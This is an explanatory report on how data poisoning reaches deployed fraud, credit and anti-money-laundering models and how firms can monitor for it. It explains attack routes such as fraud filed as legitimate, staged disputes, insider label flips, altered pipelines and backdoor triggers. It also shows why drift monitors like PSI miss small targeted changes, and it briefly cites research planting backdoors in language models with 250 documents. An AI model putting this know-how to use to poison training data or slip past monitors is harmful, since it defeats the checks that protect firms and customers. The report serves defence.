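# Monitoring deployed financial risk models for data poisoning, and responding to it

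## Risk control models, delayed outcomes and data poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration or insertion of training data to change how a machine-learning model behaves. Banks, lenders and payment firms have particular reason to worry about it because they regularly retrain their models on records that come from customers, merchants, applicants and their own staff. Anyone who can influence those records has some influence over the next version of the model.

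A risk control model produces a score that determines whether a firm accepts, holds, reviews or refuses a payment, loan or account. The main uses are fraud detection, credit scoring and anti-money-laundering, which is the search for customers who move criminal money through the financial system to disguise its origin. In *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on such systems, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that these models used to aid analysts but now increasingly make the decision themselves. A score triggers a blocked payment or an approved loan, often before anyone has looked at it.

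### From a record to a decision

Records become decisions in much the same way in all three uses. For a card payment, the raw record holds the amount, time, merchant, card and perhaps the device. Software turns this record into features, the model's numerical inputs, such as how the amount compares with the cardholder's usual spending or how many payments the card has made in the past hour. The model combines the features into a score, which the firm compares with one or more cut-offs. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes a common arrangement with two cut-offs. The firm approves everything at or below the lower one, blocks everything at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to an analyst.

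In credit scoring, the record is an application, the features describe income, debts and repayment history, and the score estimates the chance of default. Anti-money-laundering models more often score an account or a pattern of transfers over several weeks. If the score is high, an analyst decides whether to report the customer to the authorities.

The model is rarely the only control. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* chapter lists five layers for card payments. Terminal checks and blocking rules act within milliseconds, before the payment goes through. Scoring rules and the model follow in near real time and can block the card to prevent further fraud. Human investigators come last. A change in any layer alters what reaches the others, so the model's scores may look different after someone adds a blocking rule, even without any attack.

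In an invented example, a payment firm's fraud model scores 100,000 transactions a day, of which 200 (0.2%) are fraudulent. The firm holds every transaction above a fixed cut-off for review, about 500 a day. Even if the model caught all the fraud, at least 300 of the transactions held each day would be legitimate. The firm retrains the model monthly and learns most outcomes within 60 days. Over 30 days, it scores 3 million transactions and reviews 15,000. The other 2,985,000 go through without review, and most will still end up in a training set.

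### How long the truth takes

A model learns from labels, which are recorded outcomes such as "fraud", "legitimate" or "defaulted". Label delay is the time between the model's decision and when the true outcome is known. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Introduction* notes that scoring takes less than a second, while confirming a fraud usually means contacting the client and can take days or weeks.

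Labels for card fraud arrive relatively quickly. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports delays from a real detection system, measured from the first fraud on a card to the blocking of that card. Only 1% of the defrauded cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day, but a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. These figures make detection look faster than it is, because they include only frauds that somebody eventually noticed. In *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), of the fraud-detection company Feedzai, account for labels that arrive several weeks late. Many of these labels come from chargebacks, which reverse a payment after the cardholder notices it and disputes it with the bank. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, reports that payment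 firms commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model. The figures differ mostly because they measure the time to different events, so anyone quoting a label delay should say which event it is measured to.

Loan defaults take longer to identify. Lenders commonly count a loan as defaulted once a payment is 90 days overdue, so a loan with monthly instalments cannot be labelled a default until about four months after the lender grants it, and most defaults come later. In anti-money-laundering, a bank may never learn whether its suspicion was correct, because it often hears nothing more after reporting it. The label it stores is then its own analyst's opinion, which is much weaker training data than a missed payment.

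Solozobov calls the interval before labels arrive the blind period. The invented firm retrains twice before it knows most of the outcomes from a model's first day in service. If it trains only on settled records, its newest training example is two months old on the day of training and three months old when the next version takes over. If it includes recent records and treats every payment without a complaint as legitimate, it mislabels some of the 12,000 frauds of the past 60 days as legitimate. Regulated firms also validate a new version by hand before they release it, and Solozobov estimates that the wait between suspecting a problem and confirming it from outcomes can reach six months or more.

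### Outcomes nobody records

Delay matters more because many labels never arrive, and which ones are missing depends on the model's own decisions. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A lender learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. A payment firm never receives a dispute about a transaction it blocked.

Missed fraud is worse, because it leaves a transaction with a wrong label rather than no label. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, note that investigators check only a small set of transactions promptly. The labels for the rest depend on customers reporting fraud, and *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some customers rarely read their card statements. A fraud that nobody reports stays on file as a legitimate payment. At the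 invented firm, 99.5% of transactions are labelled legitimate because nobody reported them.

Deng proves that a firm cannot guarantee its model's current error rate from the observed record alone, unless it also assumes something about how quickly conditions change. The proof compares two possible worlds in which everything the firm has observed so far is identical, including all payments, scores, audits and settled labels. The payments the firm has just approved automatically are all honest in one world and all fraudulent in the other, yet any rule that uses only the observed record gives the same answer in both. The construction is extreme and does not make monitoring pointless, but every claim that a model is "still performing well" during the blind period depends on an assumption, which a careful firm writes down.

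Deng proposes auditing a random sample of the payments that the firm would otherwise have approved or blocked automatically, and adding an explicit allowance for the age of the audit results. In tests with simulated audits on three datasets, analysts had to review between 24% and 46% of all events, even with that allowance set to zero. The invented firm reviews 0.5%. If it also audited one approved payment in a thousand, analysts would have about 100 extra reviews a day. These would produce reliable labels, but because fraud is so rare, they would find only about six frauds a month even if the model missed every fraud.

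### The retraining loop

The live model is the version making decisions now, and a candidate model is a retrained version that has not yet replaced it. The live model's scores determine which records a person checks and which outcomes can be observed. The resulting labels go into the candidate's training set. The candidate then becomes the live model, and the process repeats.

Card fraud researchers have long distinguished two kinds of labels in this loop. Investigators' feedback comes quickly, but only for transactions the model scored as suspicious. The remaining labels come late and depend on whether customers complain. Using a large set of real transactions, Dal Pozzolo found that it was better to train one classifier on the feedback and another on the delayed labels, then combine their outputs. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses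 the same structure, with a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much each classifier contributes. The separation was meant to improve accuracy, but it also helps with security because it records which labels came from an employee and which from the absence of a complaint.

The loop can go wrong without any attack on the model. Suppose thieves who only want money happen on a type of purchase that the invented firm's model scores just below the cut-off. The payments go through, some victims never complain, and the records of their payments enter the next training set as legitimate. The candidate model then scores such purchases slightly lower than its predecessor did, so reviewers see fewer of them and correct fewer labels. Someone who understood the loop could produce the same effect on purpose, and Zeng and colleagues stress that in financial systems small deviations of this kind can persist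 through feedback and grow.

### Poisoning, evasion and drift

The standard reference for the vocabulary of attacks is the taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2. Its 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), sorts attacks first by whether they occur during a model's training or after its deployment.

*Data poisoning* is an attack on a model's training in which the attacker controls part of the training data, by inserting records or modifying existing ones. At the invented firm, a gang might open merchant accounts and run thousands of small payments through them on cards it owns. Nobody would dispute the payments, so the next model would learn that such merchants are safe.

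*Label flipping* is data poisoning in which the attacker changes only the labels. For example, a bribed reviewer might mark confirmed frauds as legitimate but leave each transaction's amount, merchant and time unchanged.

A *backdoor* is poisoning that makes the model misjudge only records containing a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might plant training records that combine an odd amount with a rare device setting, all labelled legitimate. The model still treats other payments normally, and months later the attacker sends fraudulent payments with the same combination. Vassilev and colleagues remark that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the later inputs. A payment fraudster can easily meet the second requirement because he sends the payments himself.

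In an *evasion* attack, the attacker shapes an input so that an unaltered model misjudges it. Vassilev and colleagues cite the case of ID.me, a service that verifies identities by face recognition. In the last half of 2020, it found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people in order to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Such attempts need no access to training data. Evasion is harder to distinguish from poisoning in a system that retrains, though, because a successful evasion that nobody reports becomes a wrongly labelled training record. The attacker's purpose separates the two, but an investigator cannot determine that purpose from the records months later.

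*Drift* is a change over time in the data or in how the data relate to outcomes, whatever its cause. The NIST glossary has no entry for it, but *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes feature drift (the inputs shift), prediction drift (the scores shift) and concept drift (the relation between inputs and outcomes shifts). In an example from Pinto and colleagues, a product goes on sale, orders surge, and the fraud model starts raising false alarms. A real fraud attack or a software change that silently empties a data field can also shift the scores. The firm should loosen the model for the sale, tighten it for the attack and repair the data feed for the software change, so staff cannot choose the right response from an alert that reports only a shift in scores.

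Retraining a model, the usual response to drift, can let in poisoned data, which can itself cause drift. Vassilev and colleagues describe research on detectors that guard industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these detectors on data collected during normal operation, because the plant's signals change over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected can train the detector to accept them, so that a later attack goes unnoticed. A fraud model that a firm retrains every month to keep up with changes in its customers' behavior has the same weakness.

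### The order of work

Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and industry sources on monitoring and sorted the techniques into six stages. Following these stages in order is a sensible way to build or evaluate a monitor.

1. **Define** what to measure, what to compare it with, and how large a difference should count. For the invented firm this includes choosing a reference period, the past stretch of data against which it compares current data.
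2. **Observe**, which means collecting the evidence. The firm has to store each score with the features and the model version behind it, and each label with its date and origin.
3. **Detect** differences in that evidence, for example with the population stability index (PSI), a measure of how far a score or feature has moved from its reference period.
4. **Notify** someone, through an automatic alert, a report or a dashboard.
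5. **Analyse** the finding to establish its cause, its severity and whether it is real.
6. **Respond** by changing the system. Sending an alert does not count as a response in this scheme.

Naveed and colleagues found that tools broadly support and largely automate observing, detecting and notifying, but that setting up the monitor, investigating a finding and acting on it still depend heavily on people. They found concept drift, the kind of drift that poisoning is most likely to produce, among the monitored properties in only two of the 94 sources.

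The last stage needs the most care when an attacker is the suspected cause. The review lists two techniques for this stage: blocking or correcting unacceptable outputs, and retraining the model automatically. Automatic retraining is reasonable for ordinary drift, but if someone has poisoned the recent data, it trains the next model on the poisoned records and deploys it.

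## How poisoned data reaches a live model and what traces it leaves

Poisoned data can reach a live model by five main routes. A fraudster can get payments past the current model, and the firm then records them as legitimate. Customers, merchants and borrowers can stage disputes or repayments. A supplier can deliver corrupted data. An employee can change labels. An engineer or intruder can alter the software that assembles the training set. Each route affects different metrics, so a firm that monitors only overall accuracy will miss most of the five.

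All five involve intent. Stale or carelessly kept records can distort a model just as badly, but Mondaq's *Poisoned At The Source*, a legal commentary on the AI supply chain, treats them as data quality failures because they require a different investigation, legal analysis and remedy.

### The public record

No bank, lender or payment firm appears to have publicly confirmed that someone poisoned one of its risk control models. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes data poisoning in its AI governance framework. Its entry lists changed labels, continuous learning and third-party feeds as ways to poison a model, but cites no incident. In Kommersant's *Интеллекту тесно в банках* (2026), Russian security companies forecast that 5–10% of targeted attacks on banks in 2026 would involve AI systems, and one company expected data poisoning to be a main tactic. The article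 describes no case of poisoning at a bank. Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026), a December round-up, covers stolen customer data and raided accounts but no poisoned model.

This is only weak evidence that poisoning does not happen. A poisoned fraud model would produce losses that look like ordinary fraud, and a firm that traced them to its training data would have little reason to disclose it. Mondaq describes a loan-scoring model with a covert bias against applicants from certain regions, but the model is hypothetical and should not be treated as a documented case. The evidence on the size of the effect comes from experiments.

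### Fraud that the bank files as legitimate

Each fraudulent payment that gets past the live model adds a wrongly labelled row to the training data. Anyone who can get one through can therefore poison the model, and many fraudsters presumably do so without knowing that it retrains.

The main study on bank data, *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, August 2023), used real transfers from an Italian bank. Because the data contained very few frauds, the researchers added synthetic ones using a procedure that banking experts had validated. The dataset under attack held 475,767 transfers, about 1% of them fraudulent. The simulated attacker had compromised the online banking of thirty customers and could choose the amount and timing of transfers from their accounts, but could not control the labels, which the bank's own system assigned. Any transfer the model passed entered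 the next training set as legitimate, but if the model flagged one, the bank froze that customer's account. The attacker tried increasingly large sums over the two simulated months.

Paladini and colleagues compared attackers with three levels of knowledge of the system. An attacker with no knowledge had only some of the victims' past transactions. One with partial knowledge also knew the model's input features and retraining schedule, and one with full knowledge could copy the model exactly. They ran each attack against six kinds of model and averaged the results of three runs.

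The paper reports that the bank detected the two less informed attackers "between 55% and 91% of the time". This is the share of the thirty victims whose accounts the bank eventually froze, though the detailed results start slightly lower, at 53%. These attacks still took between €41,995 and €388,342 on average. Even when the bank froze 91% of the victims' accounts, the attacker took €65,107. The bank never caught the fully informed attacker, who took up to €1,029,231. Partial knowledge brought no consistent advantage over none, which suggests that a bank gains little by keeping its feature list and retraining dates secret.

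Weekly and fortnightly retraining led to broadly the same losses, except when a fully informed attacker targeted a neural network. In that case, losses were roughly €460,000–€555,000 with fortnightly retraining and €730,000–€910,000 with weekly retraining. The experiment had no model that stayed fixed, so it cannot show how much of the attacker's gain came from poisoning and how much from evasion alone. It also tested no other retraining schedules, so it provides no direct evidence about a monthly schedule like the invented firm's.

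The study assumes that a theft is discovered only if the model flags it. Real customers notice missing money, and their complaints would end the attack and correct the labels, so the simulated attacks probably last too long. But the simulated models were also harder to evade than some real ones, because they flagged 4% to 9% of legitimate transfers. A fraudster can get more past a firm that holds only 0.5% of its payments.

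The poisoning rates that Paladini and colleagues report for the less informed attackers amount to about 55 to 114 records, or 0.01% to 0.02% of the dataset. That is too few to noticeably change any total for the whole dataset. The attacker also tested candidate transfers on a private imitation of the bank's model and discarded about nine in ten, so the bank would not see the failed attempts. The poisoning should, however, change the number of payments first filed as legitimate and later disputed, when these are counted separately for each segment (a subgroup of records such as one merchant type, channel or country). Another warning sign is a candidate model that scores one segment lower than the live model does on the same records.

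The researchers defended the models by turning a sample of genuine transfers into artificial frauds before each retraining and adding them to the training data, labelled as fraud. Against the less informed attackers, this cut losses by 45% to 100% for five of the six models. The sixth, which combined two detection methods, did worse, and in one configuration its losses rose by 31.89%. The paper's introduction mistakenly gives that figure as the smallest reduction. Against a fully informed attacker, the defence cut losses by 18% to 84%.

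False positives rose by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the model. The invented firm already holds at least 300 legitimate payments a day, so a similar increase would give its reviewers about 40 to 250 more each day. The defence also worked mainly by blocking the attacker's first attempts and was less effective once some had succeeded. Screening the training data for outliers did not consistently help, because the fraudulent transfers imitated each victim's normal habits.

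Paladini and colleagues believed theirs was the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. Later work has done more to identify new attacks than to establish how well defences work at a real bank. In a 2026 survey, Zeng and colleagues sort attacks on financial AI into seventeen subtypes, six of which target training and updating. They note that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks.

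### Staged disputes and repayments

Customers can influence labels without fooling the model, because the labels come from what customers do after a payment. A cardholder who falsely disputes a purchase usually just wants the money back, but a group that falsely disputes many purchases from one merchant could cause the next model to block that merchant's customers.

The nearest measurement comes from text-message spam. *SpamDam* (2024) tested a spam filter trained partly on reports from the public, some of them false. Scattered false reports lowered the filter's recall (the share of spam it caught) by at most 1.60% and had almost no effect on false alarms. The study also considered targeted attacks, in which false reports train the filter to block legitimate messages that match a chosen pattern. If payments behave similarly, scattered dishonest disputes do little harm, and a concentrated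 campaign deserves more attention. Such a campaign should show up as a jump in one merchant's dispute rate, with many of the complaints coming from new accounts or accounts that share a device or address.

Attackers can also fake good behaviour to poison training data. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* (2021) describes attackers who pose as ordinary customers of an online shop, paying for some orders and leaving others unpaid to make the shop's next fraud model less accurate. In lending, a group with linked identities might repay a run of small loans on time so that the next model rates similar applicants as low risk.

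These records are harder to find because the loans really were repaid, so an auditor who checks the labels against bank statements will find nothing wrong. Researchers call this a clean-label attack. The more useful signal is a segment that grows quickly and has almost no bad outcomes, especially if its members share phone numbers, devices or bank accounts. A lender can see that growth within weeks, long before it could see a default.

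### Data from suppliers

Risk control models also depend on data the firm does not produce. FINOS mentions market data, credit references and the watchlists banks use to check customers, and Mondaq adds data brokers and outsourced labelling. The attacker could be an employee of the supplier, an intruder in its systems, or someone who sends it false information through its normal channels.

A corrupted feed can affect the live model's current decisions as well as the next model. Suppose a supplier's device-reputation field starts marking a fraud ring's phones as trusted. The live model then lets more of the ring's payments through, and those payments enter the training set with a misleading feature and often a wrong label.

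The firm should monitor the distribution of values in each supplier's fields, the number of missing values, the share of customers who match a watchlist, and how often two suppliers disagree about the same person. A change across all of a supplier's data often begins at the same moment for every customer. This makes the source easy to identify but not the cause, because a legitimate software update at the supplier looks the same. Corruption limited to a few identities may not change these measures noticeably, and the firm may find it only by comparing the supplier's data with its own records. If labelling is outsourced, the firm can check it by having its own analysts label a sample of the same cases and measuring how often the labels agree.

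### Insiders who change labels

A reviewer, a database administrator or a contractor with access to case records can flip labels directly. Monitors that track amounts, merchants and other inputs will not detect the change.

Suppose an insider at the invented firm relabels ten confirmed frauds a day as legitimate for 30 days. The 300 altered records are 0.01% of the month's 3,000,000 rows, and a summary of the whole training set would not show them. But they are 5% of the month's 6,000 frauds, which are all the examples the model has for learning what fraud looks like. If all 300 involve a merchant type that normally has 600 frauds a month, half of that merchant type's frauds will be labelled as legitimate in the next model's training data.

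The daily fraud count would fall from 200 to 190, well within ordinary day-to-day variation, so the firm should also count label changes. It can track how many confirmed frauds each employee reverses and how many of those reversals have no supporting case note. Contradictions between records are even more useful. For example, if the firm has refunded a customer for fraud but the transaction is now labelled "legitimate", a simple query can find it the next morning.

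Research on language models gives another reason not to judge the risk of poisoning by the percentage of data affected. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint study by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Success depended on the number of tampered documents, not their share of the training data. Fraud models work differently, so the figure of 250 does not apply to them.

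The experiment in *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (Kure, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) also flipped 5% of labels, but it has problems too serious for it to be a guide to the likely damage. The paper reports that poisoning cut an insurance-fraud model's recall from 88% to 47%.

The paper describes the attack as flipping 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels in one passage, but 5% of fraud labels only in another. If 3.5% of the million claims were fraudulent, the first version would alter 50,000 labels and the second 1,750. In the first version, honest claims newly marked as fraud would outnumber the real frauds. The paper gives no source for the insurance data.

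The reported results are also inconsistent with each other. After poisoning, Kure and colleagues report a recall of 47% and a false-positive rate of 2.8%. If *p* is the share of test claims that were fraudulent, accuracy should equal 0.47*p* + 0.972(1 − *p*), which matches the reported 74.5% only if *p* is about 45%. Precision, the share of flagged claims that were fraudulent, should equal 0.47*p* / (0.47*p* + 0.028(1 − *p*)), which matches the reported 38% only if *p* is about 3.5%. One test set cannot have both values of *p*, so the drop in recall from 88% to 47% is not a sound basis for setting an alert threshold or forecasting a loss.

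### Visible label flips and hidden backdoors

Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compare the two kinds of attack more cleanly in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, although they use images. They trained three standard models to recognise handwritten digits and clothing in small images, and poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of the training examples. Random label flips reduced accuracy by up to 7 percentage points for logistic regression and up to 6.6 for a linear support vector machine. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost at most 0.75 points, so label flipping is not equally visible in every model.

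Backdoors usually reduced accuracy on normal images by less than one percentage point and never by more than 3.3, yet the poisoned models misclassified between 96.7% and 100% of the images that carried the trigger. A firm that tested such a model only on normal records would probably release it.

Flipped labels would also be less visible in payments than in this experiment. Khan and Abusaqer tested every model on clean data, but a firm that tests a candidate model on its own recent labels may be drawing them from the same corrupted source. Accuracy is also nearly useless when fraud is rare. At the invented firm, a model that approved every payment would be 99.8% accurate. To see the damage, the firm needs to measure recall on a trusted set of records with independently verified labels, kept out of training and under separate access control. A trusted set will not reveal a backdoor unless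 some of its records contain the trigger.

### Altered pipelines

A pipeline of databases, feature calculations and training scripts turns the raw records into the finished model. An engineer, an intruder or the author of a software package the firm uses could change any part of this pipeline. This is the most powerful route because the attacker can add or drop rows, alter features and labels together, or replace the model file itself.

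Some institutions use federated learning, in which they train a shared model by exchanging updates to it instead of customer records. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks in which one participant sends corrupted updates that build up over many rounds. This is strictly model poisoning, since the attacker doesn't alter anyone's training data, but the other participants still receive the corrupted model.

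Statistical monitors are least reliable when someone controls the data pipeline, because that person may also be able to shift the monitor's reference data gradually. Exact comparisons work better. The firm can rebuild a sample of the training table from the original payment records and check that it matches. It can also compare row counts and checksums, which are short codes that are computed from a file and change if anyone edits it. A mismatch may be an ordinary bug, but the firm should not train on the data until it knows the reason. The original records need separate protection because the comparison depends on their being correct.

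### Models that read labelled examples at decision time

The routes described so far mostly do their damage when the model retrains. Tabular foundation models, a newer type of model for tabular data, do not need retraining. Their developers train them once on a large body of data, and the user then supplies labelled rows along with each new case. The model classifies the case by comparing it with those rows, and its internal parameters stay fixed. If a fraud team used such a model, its stored labelled examples would serve as a training set, and a poisoned row could affect the very next decision.

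*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on network-intrusion data. Each model received 2,000 labelled rows. When ten of those rows carried a trigger and a false "benign" label, TabPFN-2.5 accepted 95.9% of malicious cases with the same trigger, and TabICL accepted 99.7%. Ordinary accuracy stayed above 99.8% even when a fifth of the rows were poisoned this way. Flipping labels without adding a trigger was a much weaker attack. With a fifth of the rows flipped, accuracy was still 98.9% for TabPFN-2.5 and 88.2% for TabICL.

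In a third kind of attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows the model received, and favoured those that most resembled the opposite class. This caused no systematic loss of accuracy, though Nassiri and colleagues tested only one way of choosing the rows.

The study also included XGBoost, a conventional model, which the researchers trained on clean data to confirm that the attack worked through the supplied examples. The backdoor never worked on XGBoost, but because of that clean training, the result does not show that conventional models are safer. The data were also easier to classify than payment data, with equal numbers of malicious and benign rows and near-perfect accuracy before any attack.

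A firm that uses such a model cannot rely on checks that run only before a new version goes live, because the version never changes. The firm has to log every addition to the example store and record which rows accompanied each decision. But removing the bad rows should end their influence at once, without retraining.

### Traces and earliest detection

The table gives the earliest point at which a firm could notice each route, assuming that it already keeps the necessary records.

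| Route | Trace | Earliest point of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted fraud filed as legitimate | Later disputes overturn "legitimate" labels, mostly in one segment; the candidate model scores that segment lower than the live model does | A random audit of approved payments; otherwise the first customer complaints |
| False disputes | One merchant's dispute rate jumps, with complaints from new or linked accounts | When the disputes arrive, before they enter a training set |
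| Staged repayments or purchases | A fast-growing segment has almost no bad outcomes, and its members share devices, addresses or bank accounts | As the segment grows, before most outcomes are known |
| Corrupted supplier data | Values, missing fields or watchlist matches change suddenly; suppliers disagree about the same person | On delivery, before the model scores anything with the new data |
| Insider label changes | One employee reverses many confirmed frauds; labels contradict refunds or case notes | The next daily check of the label-change log |
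| Altered pipeline | Row counts, checksums or a rebuilt sample do not match the original records | Before training starts; for a replaced model file, before release |
| Poisoned examples read at decision time | Unexplained additions to the example store; an unusual pattern that always carries the same label | When someone adds the rows, before the next decision uses them |

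## Monitoring inputs and scores before outcomes are known

Within hours of a payment, before a firm knows whether it was fraudulent, the firm knows which fields arrived and where they came from, how the live model scored the payment, whether that score led to a hold, and what the analyst decided. It can also score the same payment with an older model and compare the two scores.

Poisoning can disturb these signals at two points. The inputs may look unusual while the attacker is submitting records. The signals may then look normal until the firm retrains on those records and releases the new model, when scores and decisions may change even though customers are behaving as before.

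US banks must largely choose for themselves which signals to monitor. The federal banking agencies replaced their model risk guidance in April 2026, and ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) reports that the new version sets no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements. The table lists the main signals a payment firm can use before labels arrive.

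| Signal | Available | Poisoning it can show | Poisoning it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record counts, missing values and the source of each field | On arrival | A corrupted supplier feed; an altered pipeline that drops or fills in fields | Complete, plausible records, such as staged purchases |
| Feature distributions | Within a day | A burst of similar records from linked accounts; a supplier field whose values shift | Flipped labels; a few hundred records spread across the data |
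| Score distribution | Within a day | A new model that scores many payments differently | Changes confined to a small segment or to a backdoor's trigger |
| Hold and approval rates | Within hours | A new model that approves more of one kind of payment, or blocks one merchant's customers | Changes that cancel out, such as extra honest payments held in place of missed frauds |
| Analyst overrides | Hours to days | A model trained on false disputes, which holds more honest customers; a reviewer who releases unusually many payments | Fraud that the model approves, because no analyst looks at it |
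| Disagreement with a frozen model or a rule set | Within hours of a release | A new model that approves payments the older one would have held | Poison that the older model also learned; a backdoor that nobody has used yet |

### The limits of monitoring without labels

None of these signals uses final outcomes, so the measures of inputs and scores cannot detect label flipping directly. Solozobov (2026) checked this in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, using 1.37 million loans from the US lending platform Lending Club. Solozobov trained a simple model on loans from 2008 and ran four monitors on each later year up to 2018. The monitors measured changes in the scores, the input features, the uncertainty of the predictions and the model's confidence.

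Solozobov then flipped 3% of the default labels in the first monitored year, rising to 25% from the fifth year onwards. All four monitors gave the same readings as before because none of them uses labels, and the paper presents this result as a check that the test software worked. The model in this experiment was never retrained. At a firm that does retrain, flipped labels can change the scores once the next model goes live, so these monitors cannot detect the flipping between the first altered label and that release.

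A model can also deteriorate without much change in these monitors, even without tampering. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) reports a simulation using mental-health data in which a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 and no label-free monitor gave a reliable warning. A detector that used labels responded soon after the decline began if labels arrived at once, several steps late if they were delayed by a week, and never within the simulated period if they took as long as real mental-health outcomes do. The setting is very different from payments, but the result is a reason not to treat a lack of alerts as proof that a model still works.

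### Measuring a change in a distribution

Three measures are common for comparing current data with a reference period. To calculate the population stability index (PSI), the firm divides a score or feature into bands. If *rᵢ* is the share of records in band *i* during the reference period and *cᵢ* is the current share, then

PSI = Σ (*cᵢ* − *rᵢ*) × ln(*cᵢ* / *rᵢ*)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the result for every band. PSI is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. By custom, 0.1 is a warning level and 0.2 or 0.25 indicates a large change.

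Suppose the invented firm divides its scores into ten bands that each held 10% of payments in the reference period. The lowest band now holds 12%, the highest holds 8%, and the others are unchanged. The lowest band contributes 0.02 × ln(1.2), or about 0.0036, and the highest contributes −0.02 × ln(0.8), or about 0.0045. PSI is therefore about 0.008, less than a tenth of the warning level, even though the highest band, which is the riskiest, has lost a fifth of its payments, or 2,000 a day.

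PSI is even less informative about the payments the firm holds, because these are only the top 0.5%. Even if they had their own band and the number in it fell from 500 a day to one, PSI would be only about 0.03. The firm should count the payments it holds each day to detect such a drop.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each period with the average of the two. With *mᵢ* = (*rᵢ* + *cᵢ*) / 2,

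JSD = ½ Σ *rᵢ* × ln(*rᵢ* / *mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *cᵢ* × ln(*cᵢ* / *mᵢ*)

JSD runs from zero, when the distributions are identical, to ln 2 (about 0.69), when they don't overlap at all. Some software uses base-2 logarithms, which make the maximum 1. JSD can be calculated even when a band is empty in one of the two periods, whereas the PSI formula is then undefined without an adjustment.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic needs no bands. If *R(x)* is the share of reference records with a value of *x* or less, and *C(x)* is the same share in the current data, then

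KS = the largest value of |*C(x)* − *R(x)*| over all *x*

In the ten-band example, JSD is about 0.001 and the KS statistic, measured at the band edges, is 0.02. Switching measures would not solve the firm's problem, because none of them gives extra weight to the risky end of the scale. A change confined to the top 0.5% of scores can move the KS statistic by at most 0.005.

These measures can also be high when nothing is wrong. Solozobov found that the PSI of Lending Club's input features exceeded 0.5 in every year after 2008, without any tampering, because borrowers and lending standards had changed. By 2012 all four monitors were past their alert levels, and they stayed there. Adding artificial noise to the 2013 data raised the PSI of the scores from 1.03 to 1.21. A real lender would have no untouched copy of the data for comparison, so it could not tell how much of the 1.21 was ordinary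 drift.

Payment data may be more stable over short periods. In an unaltered fraud dataset covering 182 days, the same monitoring software measured a feature PSI below 0.07 throughout. Solozobov also cites work on deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant, but none of the differences mattered in practice. With a large enough sample, even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

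### SAMM: finding the transactions behind an alert

Feedzai's SAMM, short for Streaming system for Automatic Model Monitoring, is one of the few monitors of this kind with a published test on real payments. Pinto and colleagues designed it to catch sudden changes that develop over hours or days. It works as follows:

1. **Fill two windows with scores.** The recent window contains as many transactions as the firm handles in half a day on average. The reference window contains three days' worth and ends where the recent window begins. At the invented firm these would be 50,000 and 300,000 transactions. Fixing the number of transactions, rather than the number of hours, keeps random variation more comparable between busy and quiet times.
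2. **Compare them.** With every new transaction, SAMM recalculates the JSD between the two sets of scores.
3. **Check the threshold.** SAMM raises an alert when the JSD exceeds the 95th percentile of its own earlier values. A streaming algorithm updates this percentile with each transaction, so the system need not store the full history. About 5% of values will lie above such a threshold even if nothing unusual ever happens.
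4. **Look for what is different.** After an alert, SAMM trains an auxiliary model to tell the recent transactions from the reference ones, using their features and scores. It first discards any feature that merely tracks the passage of time, which would let the auxiliary model separate the windows by date.
5. **Rank the transactions.** The report lists the 100 recent transactions that the auxiliary model finds most distinctive, along with the features that set them apart. A plot shows how quickly the JSD falls when these transactions are removed in order, compared with removing transactions at random.

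The ranking could be the most useful part in a poisoning case, because a list of transactions that share a merchant or a device gives an investigator somewhere to start, which a PSI of 0.15 does not. The list is only a lead, though, because a popular new product would produce a similar one.

Pinto and colleagues tested SAMM on five datasets with more than 22 million online transactions, each covering up to eight months. Three came from regions served by an on-demand transport company and two from regions served by an online retailer. The researchers produced 52 reports on real alerts and 48 control reports from periods when the JSD was close to zero. Data scientists who worked with the data rated each report from 1 to 5 on how confident they were that the alert was real and how clearly they could see a pattern in the transactions.

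Overall, they were more confident about the real alerts than about the controls (*p* = 0.037, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance less than 4% of the time if the two kinds of report were alike), but they did not see significantly clearer patterns in them (*p* = 0.22). For the transport company, they rated the real alerts significantly higher on both questions. For the retailer, neither difference was significant (*p* = 0.37 and 0.82), and the researchers concede that many of those alerts may have been false.

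When the data scientists saw the removal plot, their confidence ratings separated alerts from controls much more sharply for both companies. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the plot displays the JSD itself and the researchers had chosen the control periods for their near-zero JSD. The plot therefore partly revealed which reports were alerts and which were controls.

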